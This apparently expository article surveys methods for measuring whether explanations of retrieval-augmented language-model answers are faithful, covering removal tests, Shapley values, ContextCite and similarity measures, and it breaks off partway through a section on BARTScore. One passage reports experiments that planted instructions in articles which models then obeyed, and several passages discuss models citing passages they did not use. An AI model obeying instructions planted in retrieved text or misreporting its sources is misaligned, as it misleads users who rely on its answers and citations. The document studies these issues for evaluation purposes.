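# Measuring the faithfulness of explanations for retrieval-augmented language models: text similarity, language-model judges and human relevance labels

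## What an explanation of a retrieval-augmented answer claims

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages fetched for it. Search assistants work this way, as do many systems for medical questions and legal drafting. An explanation of a RAG answer states which parts of the fetched text the answer depended on. It may be a list of scores, one per passage, or a citation in brackets after a sentence. It can be wrong, since the model may have learned the answer in training and the cited passage may have made no difference. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what the model used. Measuring faithfulness is difficult because the usual measures (text similarity, the verdict of another language model, relevance labels from people) each compare something slightly different.

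### From question to answer

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the three stages of a typical system retrieval, knowledge augmentation and generation. To prepare for retrieval, the system cuts its documents, such as web pages and PDFs, into chunks before any question comes in. It converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. When a question comes in, the system converts it into a vector too and fetches the chunks that match it best. Augmentation often means simply pasting those chunks into the prompt. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of that prompt.

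*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for retrieving passages. A model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models are poor at memorising facts that their training text rarely mentions. The passages can fill both gaps, but an ordinary retriever also fetches them when the model could answer without them, as with a question about the capital of Germany. A RAG answer can therefore come from the passages in the prompt or from knowledge stored in the model's weights (model memory, for short), and the text can look the same either way.

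### Scores and citations

Many explanation methods produce scores, but they differ in what they score. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents. It gives each retrieved document a Shapley value, which is the document's average contribution over all the orders in which the documents could be added. *MaxShapley* (2025) also gives each source a credit. The credits have to explain the answer that the system displayed, even where the dataset lists a different answer as correct.

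Other methods work at the level of sentences. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave the name "context attribution" to the task of finding which parts of the context, if any, caused the model to write a given statement. The possibility of finding nothing matters because a method that always identifies a source in the context will do so even when the model answered from memory.

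Some explanations are finer still and score single tokens, the words or word fragments that models process. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes such an explanation as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ estimates how much the $i$-th token mattered to the output. The scores can come from masking a token and seeing how the output changes, following the gradients from the output back to the input, or reading off the model's attention weights. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, give the example of a passage that puts the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", a good explanation gives that word in the passage the highest score. One score per token cannot show that two words mattered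 only as a pair, such as a name in the question and the same name in the passage.

Citations are different because the model writes them itself. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used a fairly representative prompt. It tells the model to add a bracketed number after information from the document, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation when the document is irrelevant, and never to cite information that it didn't get from the document. The last instruction explicitly requires faithfulness, but a citation is also generated text, and producing it in the same output as the answer doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the document. Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources to attach, which makes the citations unfaithful by design, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

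*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asks the model for a more direct statement than a citation. The model must end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON" and lists the pieces of outside information that influenced the answer, or says "none". The list can leave out a piece that did influence the answer (an omission) or include one that did not (a false attribution). The scoring gives 0.50 both to a model that lists everything and to one that lists nothing, so it rewards neither habit.

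Whatever its form, an explanation of this kind amounts to a claim about how the answer came about. With scores that is easy to see, because a score has no other meaning. With citations it is murkier. As Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, observe, a citation carries two claims at once, that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, had already given the two their own names: a corroborative attribution points to a source that backs up the output, and a contributive one points to a source that influenced it. (They were thinking mainly of influence from training data, but the distinction carries over to passages in a prompt.)

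### Faithful answers and faithful explanations

Unfortunately, the word "faithfulness" is used for both. In much RAG software it describes answers. Es and colleagues call an answer faithful to the retrieved context if its claims can be inferred from that context. Their toolkit, also named Ragas, uses one language-model call to break the answer into short statements and another to judge whether the context supports each one. The score is the fraction of statements that the context supports. In an example on Ragas' *Faithfulness* page, the context calls Einstein German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879 contains two statements, of which the context supports one, so it scores 0.5.

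That fraction does not depend on how the model arrived at its answer. A model that ignored the passage in the prompt and wrote "14 March 1879" from memory would score 1.0. Amazon Web Services has a metric of the same name, which its *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* describes as measuring how well responses avoid hallucination with respect to the retrieved texts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, gives "groundedness" as a synonym and adds that an answer can be faithful in this sense to an incorrect passage.

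These are reasonable things to measure, but they don't show how the system reached its answer. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* nevertheless describes the same fraction of supported claims as addressing explainability and transparency. Researchers also still use the older meaning of "faithfulness". *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness gap" for cases where an answer is correct but its citations don't support it.

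Wallat and colleagues distinguish citation faithfulness from answer faithfulness. They call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal impact on it. The causal condition is new, and it is the one that concerns explanations. Keeping support in the definition seems less helpful. Suppose a passage gives the year in which work on a bridge began, and the model misreads it as the year of opening. An explanation that names this passage is accurate about the model's behaviour, even though the passage doesn't support the answer, and anyone debugging the system would want that explanation. It is therefore clearer to call the relation between passage and statement "support", and to keep "faithfulness" for the relation between an explanation and what the model used.

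### Plausibility, support and relevance

Faithfulness is usually discussed alongside plausibility, and the standard reference for both is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this use of "faithful" to a 1985 publication. They criticize researchers for conflating the two properties, and illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing explanation that is wrong about the model leaves the judge worse off than one that looks like nonsense.

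An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails, and no method would meet a yes-or-no standard.

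Research on support developed separately. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. Its main test is whether, given a passage P and a statement s, it sounds right to say "According to P, s". Evaluators often grade the degree of support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) distinguishes full support, partial support (the passage backs some of the sentence) and no support. Graders compare the answer sentence with the cited passage and don't consider how the model came to write the sentence.

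Relevance describes how a passage relates to the question, so people can judge it before any answer exists. A relevance label is a person's mark that a passage, sentence or word matters for answering. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects such labels for RAG. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from 0 to 4 for long questions with several parts. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the question and 1 if it is on topic but addresses no part of the question. Higher grades depend on how many parts the passage covers.

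A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and a passage stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Suppose the model answers "Berlin" from memory and then cites the passage because it agrees with the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. An assessor would mark the passage as relevant and a reader would find the citation plausible, even though the model would have written "Berlin" without it.

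### Four passages and two cases

A slightly larger example is useful for comparing measures. Take an invented question, the year in which a small town's footbridge opened, with 1931 as the correct answer. The retriever returns four passages:

- Passage A, from a local history page, states that the bridge opened in 1931.
- Passage B, a newspaper item about repairs, mentions in passing that the bridge opened in 1931.
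- Passage C describes the ironwork and the designer of the bridge and gives no opening date.
- Passage D is about making cheese.

The duplication of A and B is deliberate. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* notes that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, which is a problem for any method that gives each passage its own score. Jacovi and Goldberg say that such methods have hidden assumptions, including that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. That assumption fails for A and B because either passage alone would be enough.

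In case 1, the model has not learned when the bridge opened. It answers "1931", and unless this was a lucky guess, the year came from A, B or both. A faithful explanation therefore attributes the year to A, B or both, and not to C or D, but the text of the answer does not show how much A and B each contributed.

In case 2 the model already knows the year from its training, and it gives the same answer with the same four passages in the prompt. Here we can't tell even broadly how it produced the answer. It may have answered from memory, or it may have taken the year from a passage regardless of what it knew. Abbas and colleagues tested models by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant and asking the question again. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original fact without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. A model that knows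 a fact can therefore still answer from the passages. If the model did answer from memory in case 2, it is slightly odd to ask for a faithful citation. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model should then cite itself or cite nothing.

### What there is to check against

Measures based on text similarity compare the model's original answer with the answer it gives after someone deletes part of the input. Researchers can compare the model's probabilities directly when those are available. Measures based on relevance labels compare the passages an explanation ranks highest with the passages people marked as relevant to the question. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade, compares the text of an answer, citation or explanation with the text of the passages.

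An explanation cannot be checked against a log of what the model used, because no such log exists. Every passage in the prompt, relevant or not, goes through the same computation, which produces a huge quantity of numbers with no labels marking what was used. The output doesn't show this either, because, as van Dort and Heuss stress, a model can produce identical text whether it took the information from a document or from memory. They conclude that researchers have to look inside the model, but researchers must still interpret what they find there. People also can't supply the missing record by hand, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

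Researchers can arrange cases where the source of an answer can be identified. In the Ankara example, Sun and colleagues first make sure that the passage contradicts what the model would say unaided, so that they can trace an answer of "Ankara" to the passage. They then check whether the explanation points to it. Abbas and colleagues' false variants work the same way. Both methods depend on a conflict between passage and memory, which is rare in ordinary retrieval. Much more often the passages agree with what the model already knows, as A and B do in case 2, and then it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which source it came from.

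## Removing passages and measuring the model's probabilities

If passage A mattered to the answer "1931", then taking A out of the prompt should make that answer less likely. That is the idea behind a removal test. It needs no conflict between passage and memory, so it works on ordinary questions, but it does need the model's probabilities. (Where a provider hides them, researchers compare the wording of the old and new answers instead.)

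### Scoring the same answer again

A language model generates one token at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

The model first answers the question with all the passages in the prompt. The researcher then deletes a passage, appends the original answer to the shortened prompt, and measures the probability the model now assigns to each token of that answer. This takes only one pass through the model, because all the tokens are known in advance. The effect of the deletion is the difference between the answer's log-probabilities with and without the passage.

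Suppose in case 1 the answer "1931" has a probability of 0.98 with all four passages and 0.01 without A and B. The log probability falls by ln 0.98 − ln 0.01, or about 4.6, so the answer is 98 times less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant to a statement if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, or about 0.7 on this scale.

Keeping the answer fixed makes different deletions comparable, but it causes two problems. First, the probability applies only to one exact wording. If a deletion shifts the model from "The bridge opened in 1931" to "It opened in 1931", the log-probability of the original sentence falls although the meaning is the same. Second, later sentences can depend on earlier ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, which stays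 in place during the test, so deleting the passage with the birth year may hardly change the probability of the second sentence.

### Grading an explanation

A single deletion measures one passage. To grade a whole explanation, researchers delete the parts that it ranks highest and see how far the probability falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two such measures for text classifiers, models that choose a label for a text:

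$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the full input, $r$ is the part that the explanation picks out, and $m(x)_j$ is the probability of the label $j$ that the model predicted from the full input. Comprehensiveness is the drop in this probability when $r is removed from the input, so a good explanation scores high. Sufficiency is the drop when only $r$ is kept, and a good explanation scores near zero because the selected text should be enough for the same prediction. A negative comprehensiveness is odd because it means the model became more confident after losing the text that supposedly led to its prediction.

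Both formulas need a definite selection of tokens, and an explanation that scores every token doesn't provide one. DeYoung and colleagues therefore deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. They also ran the test with random scores for comparison. On film reviews, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, while LIME, an older method that fits a simple model to the effects of random deletions, gave 0.187. On a dataset of sentence pairs with about 16 tokens each, LIME reached 0.437, but attention weights got only 0.105, slightly more than the 0.081 for random scores. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention weights did worse than random scores on the same dataset, with 0.583 against 0.487.

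For generated answers, the usual counterpart of comprehensiveness is the top-k drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues defined in *ContextCite*. Write $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the retrieved text, $R$ for the original answer and $T_k$ for the $k$ parts of the text with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q).$$

If deleting the passages that one method scores highest causes a larger drop in the model's probability than deleting those another method scores highest, the first method has found text that mattered more. However, the drop depends only on which passages score highest, so an explanation could identify those correctly even if its other scores were meaningless.

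The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took it over from research on training data, where it served to test claims about which training examples had shaped a prediction. The researcher draws $m$ random selections of the sources, such as passages or sentences. Each selection is a vector $v$ with a 1 for every source that stays and a 0 for every source that goes. For each one the researcher measures $f(v)$, the probability of the original answer, and also computes a prediction by adding up the explanation's scores $\tau_i$ for the sources that stay:

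$$\hat f(v) = \sum_i \tau_i v_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f(v_1), \dots, \hat f(v_m)\}\big)$$

The symbol $\rho$ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists put the selections in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Using a sum for the prediction assumes that the effects of sources add up.

### Leave-one-out and random removals

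Removal can also produce the scores in the first place. The most obvious way is leave-one-out: delete each source $s_i$ on its own and use the drop as its score,

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q).$$

By definition, no other method can beat this one on the top-1 drop. It takes $n + 1$ passes through the model for $n$ sources, so four passages need only five. Treating each sentence as a source takes much more computation. In TyDi QA, a dataset that pairs questions with entire Wikipedia articles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an average of 166 sentences per article and 872 in the longest.

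*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Two prompts that differ only from the tenth sentence onwards share all the computation before it, and storing that computation for reuse cuts the total by about half. Another shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that made a difference. The largest speedup comes from using a small model of the same family, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, to score the answer that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote. Liu and colleagues call the results faithful in the sense that they stay close to the large model's true leave-one-out scores, so any flaws in those scores carry over.

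ContextCite deletes many sentences at once. It keeps or drops each one at random with equal probability, measures the probability of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the logit of that probability, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, from which sentences were present, and each sentence's weight is its score. The model uses the logit because a linear prediction of the probability itself could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. LASSO, the fitting procedure, sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This sparsity is also why so few rounds of deletion are needed. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total.

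Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries, with answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and plain text similarity on both the top-k drop and LDS. Averaged attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. LDS somewhat favours ContextCite because it tests the method on random removals, the same kind it learns from.

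A different experiment is more persuasive because the cause of the answer was known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in articles, such as an order to begin the answer with certain words, and kept only the cases where the model followed them. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused even without the planted text. But planted instructions are about the easiest case for a removal test, because nothing else in the article repeats them and the model could not have learned them beforehand.

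Thirty-two extra passes per answer is a lot of computation for a system with many users. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) moves this work to a training stage. Its method, AT2, runs removals on a set of training examples and learns to predict their results by adjusting how much each attention head counts. Attention heads are among the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens. For a new answer, AT2 only combines attention weights that the model has already computed. It did about as well as methods that run many removals on every example.

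### Shapley values

Leave-one-out tests each passage against a prompt that contains all the others. The Shapley value tests it against every possible selection of the others. For passage $i$ among $n$ passages,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all passages, $S$ runs over the selections without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the value of a selection, for instance the probability of the original answer when the prompt contains only $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the passages in $S$ come before $i$.

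The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies it to documents and lists four conditions that no other rule meets together. The scores must add up to the total value, which in general means the value with all documents minus the value with none. Documents that contribute equally to every selection must get equal scores, and a document that never adds anything must get zero. When two value functions are added together, each document's score must equal the sum of its scores under the two functions.

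Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ pieces of text requires evaluating the model on all $2^n$ selections of them. Four passages need 16 evaluations and ten need 1,024, but 166 sentences would need far too many to run, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of selections. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) name this amount of computation as one of two main difficulties with Shapley values for language models. The other is that researchers have not agreed whether to remove a piece of text by deleting it, masking it or replacing it with something neutral.

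### The footbridge example

With only four passages, we can do the whole calculation by hand. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the model still answers "1931" when the prompt contains the passages in $S$, and 0 otherwise.

In case 1 the model doesn't know the year, so $v(S) = 1$ whenever $S$ includes A or B. If A is removed, B still supplies the year, so A's leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0. B scores zero for the same reason. Removing C or D makes no difference either, so all four passages score zero.

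A makes a difference only when it joins a selection without B. There are four such selections: the empty one, C alone, D alone, and C with D. Their Shapley weights are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so A's Shapley value is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for B.

| Passage | Leave-one-out, case 1 | Shapley value, case 1 | Either method, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (states the year) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
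| B (also states the year) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C (ironwork and designer) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (cheese) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A and B together lowers the value from 1 to 0, so the Shapley explanation has a top-2 drop of 1. Its top-1 drop is 0 because removing either one leaves the other in the prompt. Leave-one-out produces a four-way tie. With random tie-breaking, its top two are A and B in one of six draws, so its average top-2 drop is 1/6.

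Over all 16 selections, the Shapley scores have an LDS of about 0.82, and an explanation that gives A all the credit has an LDS of 0.58. The LDS is undefined for leave-one-out, which predicts the same value for every selection and so gives no ranking. No scores can reach an LDS of 1 here, because they would have to predict the same value for A alone, B alone and the two together, and no positive numbers satisfy $a = b = a + b$.

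Two explanations with the same comprehensiveness can differ in sufficiency. In case 1, an explanation that names only A and one that names only D both have a comprehensiveness of 0. But A alone is enough for the answer and D alone is not, so the first explanation has a sufficiency score of 0 (ideal) and the second has a score of 1 (the worst possible).

In case 2 the model can give the year without any passage, so $v(S) = 1$ for every selection, including the empty one. Every score and every drop is therefore 0. Sufficiency is misleading here, because the model still answers "1931" when given only D, the passage about cheese, so D gets a perfect sufficiency score.

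### Passages that hide each other

Duplication causes the zeros for A and B in case 1, which are plainly wrong as an account of where the year came from. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure among cooperating AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one of them changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives them all zero, whereas a reasonable method should credit both clones equally. Milder distortions appear without clones. In one of the paper's cases, three roles had reference scores of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

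Deleting several passages at once helps, but less so when many passages contain the same information. A linear fit to the 16 values of case 1 gives A and B one half each, the same as their Shapley values. With five passages that all state the year, each has a Shapley value of 1/5 but a linear weight of only 1/16. If a coin toss decides whether to delete each passage, all five are deleted once in 32 tries on average, and a run of 32 removals has a better than one-in-three chance of never deleting all five. The answer then survives every removal, and the fit has no data on what happens without the year. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear model breaks down when many sources contain the same information. They suggest leaving a few removals out of the fit and checking the LDS on them before trusting the scores.

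How often this matters depends on the text. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the drop in probability from deleting a paragraph and the sum of the drops from deleting each of its sentences, so sentences within a paragraph rarely duplicated one another. In search results for a popular question, however, several pages will often repeat the same fact.

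### Prompts that the model would never normally see

The probability can also drop because the shortened text is strange, rather than because information is missing. Models behave unpredictably on strange text, and a 16-word input with half its words removed, for instance, barely resembles language.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes training the model on such inputs by including each example twice in a batch, once whole and once with most of its tokens removed at random. This made the models much more robust to deletions. The method is reasonable for someone building a classifier, but less useful for explaining a finished language model, because few people can afford to retrain one and retraining would produce a different model.

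Deleting whole passages is safer than deleting words, because a prompt with three passages looks much like a prompt with four. Deleting sentences falls in between. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that removing one sentence can change the meaning of another. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", the last sentence is about Charlie, but without the middle sentence it is about John. A removal test would then measure the effect of a false statement that it had introduced.

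### When the model already knows

In case 2, two passages state the answer and both score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among ContextCite's unintuitive behaviours but don't regard it as an error. The scores are meant to measure what caused the answer, so if the model relied on what it learned in training and not on the passages, the passages should score zero.

This reply is right about one kind of influence. The model would have written "1931" with or without A and B, so an explanation that called them necessary would be false. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the top-k drop and LDS can't provide evidence against the zeros, because they also work by removing passages.

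The zero doesn't show whether the model read the year from a passage when the passage was there. A model that can get an answer from either a passage or memory may use the passage and rely on memory only when the passage is removed. In tests by Abbas and colleagues with altered passages, Qwen2.5-7B mostly followed the passages even where it knew the original fact. It would still have answered those questions correctly without the original passages, so a removal test on the 0-or-1 scale would have scored the originals at zero, although the model usually wrote whatever the passages it was given stated.

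Log-probabilities are less coarse than a score of 0 or 1, so they might show a slight loss of confidence. A fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.80, for example, lowers the log-probability by about 0.2. But removing a passage that has a duplicate could just as well cause that drop, and so could removing an irrelevant passage if its absence makes the prompt a little odd.

### Shapley values on real retrieved passages

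*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* presents RAG-E, a framework that uses Shapley values to compare what a retriever ranked first with what the model relied on. RAG-E keeps the original answer fixed and scores each passage separately for every token of that answer.

To save model calls, RAG-E evaluates at most $\min(2^n, 10n)$ selections from $n$ passages. That covers all 32 selections for five passages, but only 100 of the 1,024 for ten. It draws the selections in complementary pairs, so a prompt with A and C is paired with one with B and D. It then estimates the Shapley values from a small subset of the results using Kernel SHAP, a standard method that fits a linear model with special weights. It repeats this 200 times with different subsets and averages the estimates to get the final score. The repetitions take little compute because they reuse the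 same model outputs. With ten passages, answering and explaining took 27.7 seconds on average, compared with 27.1 for ordinary Kernel SHAP.

The researchers checked the accuracy of their estimates on 200 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. Each question had five passages, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. With 20 selections and at least 40 repetitions, their estimates were significantly closer to the exact values than those of Kernel SHAP, but the difference may be too small to matter in practice. The researchers also ran a test that removes passages from the highest score down, then from the lowest up, and measures the gap between the two curves. With 20 selections, RAG-E's method, Kernel SHAP and LIME all scored 0.71, compared with 0.72 for exact Shapley values and 0.00 for random scores.

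ContextCite scored only 0.38 on that test, but it gives each passage one score for the whole answer, so the researchers had to spread that score evenly over the tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the opposite order when they measured the top-k drop, with their own fitting method ahead of Kernel SHAP.

For the main experiment, the researchers combined two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, with three generators, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions came from PopQA (200 questions about people, films and other entities), QAMPARI (100 questions with several answers each) and TREC CAsT 2019 (100 questions from conversational search). Each generator received the retriever's ten top-ranked passages, in order. The researchers counted the top-ranked passage as wasted if it was not among the three passages with the highest Shapley scores. It was wasted for 16.0% of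 the QAMPARI questions with DRAGON and Qwen, and for 77.5% of the PopQA questions with DRAGON and Llama. With Gemma, it was wasted for about 41% of the PopQA questions with either retriever.

If the scores put ten passages in a random order, any given passage would miss the top three 70% of the time, which is not far below the upper figure of 77.5%. So on PopQA, Llama's reliance on passages had essentially no connection with which passage the retriever ranked first. Irrelevant passages can account for at most 18 of the 77.5 percentage points, because DRAGON's first passage was relevant for 82% of the PopQA questions.

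Duplicates and model memory could account for much of the rest. The PopQA passages come from Wikipedia, and many in one list can come from the same article, as they did for a question about the film *May*. If several of them contain the answer, they share the credit and their order is close to arbitrary. If the model answers from memory, all the scores are near zero and their order is mostly noise. Qwen did this when asked who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time". The retriever had fetched passages on pharaohs, football and India. Qwen replied that none of them helped and correctly named William Blake.

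## Using text similarity when only the answer is visible

Many commercial language models return an answer without the probabilities behind it, so a removal test on them has to compare text. The researcher deletes a passage, has the model write a new answer, and estimates the passage's influence from how similar the new answer is to the old one.

Some explanation tools use text similarity without removing any passages. They compare the answer with each passage and present the most similar one as the source. This comparison measures shared content, but by itself it does not show that the model used the passage, since an answer from memory can match just as well. People call both this method and the removal-based one "semantic similarity", so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

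### How RAG-Ex works

Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-Ex*, built an explanation framework on answer-to-answer comparison, and they set out its steps again in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (2025). The program splits the prompt into sentences and deletes one of them. The model answers the shortened prompt, and the program compares this new answer $r_i$ with the original answer $y$. It then puts the sentence back and deletes the next one. At the end it normalises the similarities and reverses them, so that a sentence gets a high weight if its removal changed the answer a lot. Dividing by the total is one simple way to do this:

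$$w_i = \frac{1 - \text{sim}(y, r_i)}{\sum_j \big(1 - \text{sim}(y, r_j)\big)}$$

This method is leave-one-out with similarity in place of log-probability. Sudhi and colleagues tried other ways of altering the prompt and preferred this one because it gave the most intuitive explanations, which matched users' own annotations with an F1 score of 76.9%. Intuitive explanations are plausible but may not be faithful, and Sudhi and colleagues call theirs approximate and accept that they don't necessarily show how the model works.

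Normalising can turn tiny changes in the answer into large differences in weight, as case 1 of the footbridge example shows. Deleting any single passage leaves the year in the answer, because A and B both state it, but may change the wording slightly. Suppose the new answers have similarities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92 to the original after the removal of A, B, C and D. The dissimilarities are 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives passage D a weight of 0.5, so half of the answer appears to depend on D, even though D is about cheese and removing it barely changed the answer.

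Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for a similarity measure, since the researcher can check whether the model picked a different option. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) does this with medical exam questions. The system retrieves a chain of linked facts, such as "X has risk factor Y", and deletes an entity, a relation or a whole fact from it. In one example, the model classified a newborn's condition as "an association". Deleting only the words "has risk factor" changed the answer to "a sequence", but deleting the whole fact containing those words left the answer unchanged. Since removing more text had less effect, the switch may have come from the broken phrase and not from missing information.

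The main advantage of comparing answers is that it works with any model that returns text. The comparison takes little compute and is repeatable, because an embedding model with fixed weights always gives the same two texts the same score. Generating the new answers takes more compute, because the model needs a separate pass for every token. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that runs this kind of test, but they switched the test off for their full evaluation of 7,405 questions. With ten passages per question, it would have required eleven answers to each.

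### Four ways to compare two answers

The commonest measure is the cosine of two embeddings. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine depends on the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but three are enough to show the calculation. For $u = (2, 1, 2)$ and $v = (2, 2, 1)$, the dot product is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both lengths are 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1.

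Cosine similarities below 1 are hard to interpret because they depend so much on the embedding model. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, measured the similarity between correct and false answers to 500 questions from HaluEval, a common test set. For the same pairs of answers, the average cosine was 0.11 with one embedding model and 0.78 with another.

BERTScore compares the answers token by token. Every token gets its own vector, which also reflects the words around it. Each token in the new answer $r$ is then paired with the most similar token in the original answer $y$, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Recall is the same calculation in the other direction:

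$$P = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_{b \in r} \max_{a \in y} \cos(a, b), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{a \in y} \max_{b \in r} \cos(a, b), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the original answer is "Opened in 1931" and the new one is "Opened in 1913". If the matching tokens have similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.85, then precision, recall and $F$ are all 0.93. Now suppose the original is just "1931" and the new answer is "It opened in 1931". The year matches with 0.90, so recall is 0.90. The other three tokens have no close match, and if their similarities are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.40, precision is only 0.53 and $F$ is 0.66. With these invented but plausible numbers, the answer with the wrong year scores much higher than the one with the right year.

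Muhamed (2025), in *CCRS*, objects to using BERTScore to evaluate RAG answers because it does not check whether the retrieved text supports them. This matters less in a removal test, where we only need to establish whether the answer changed. But a measure that doesn't reliably penalise false statements can also miss a change from a true statement to a false one.

BARTScore uses probabilities, though not those of the model under study. BART is a smaller language model that reads one text and generates another. Researchers give it the original answer as input and measure the average log-probability that it assigns to the tokens of the new answer:

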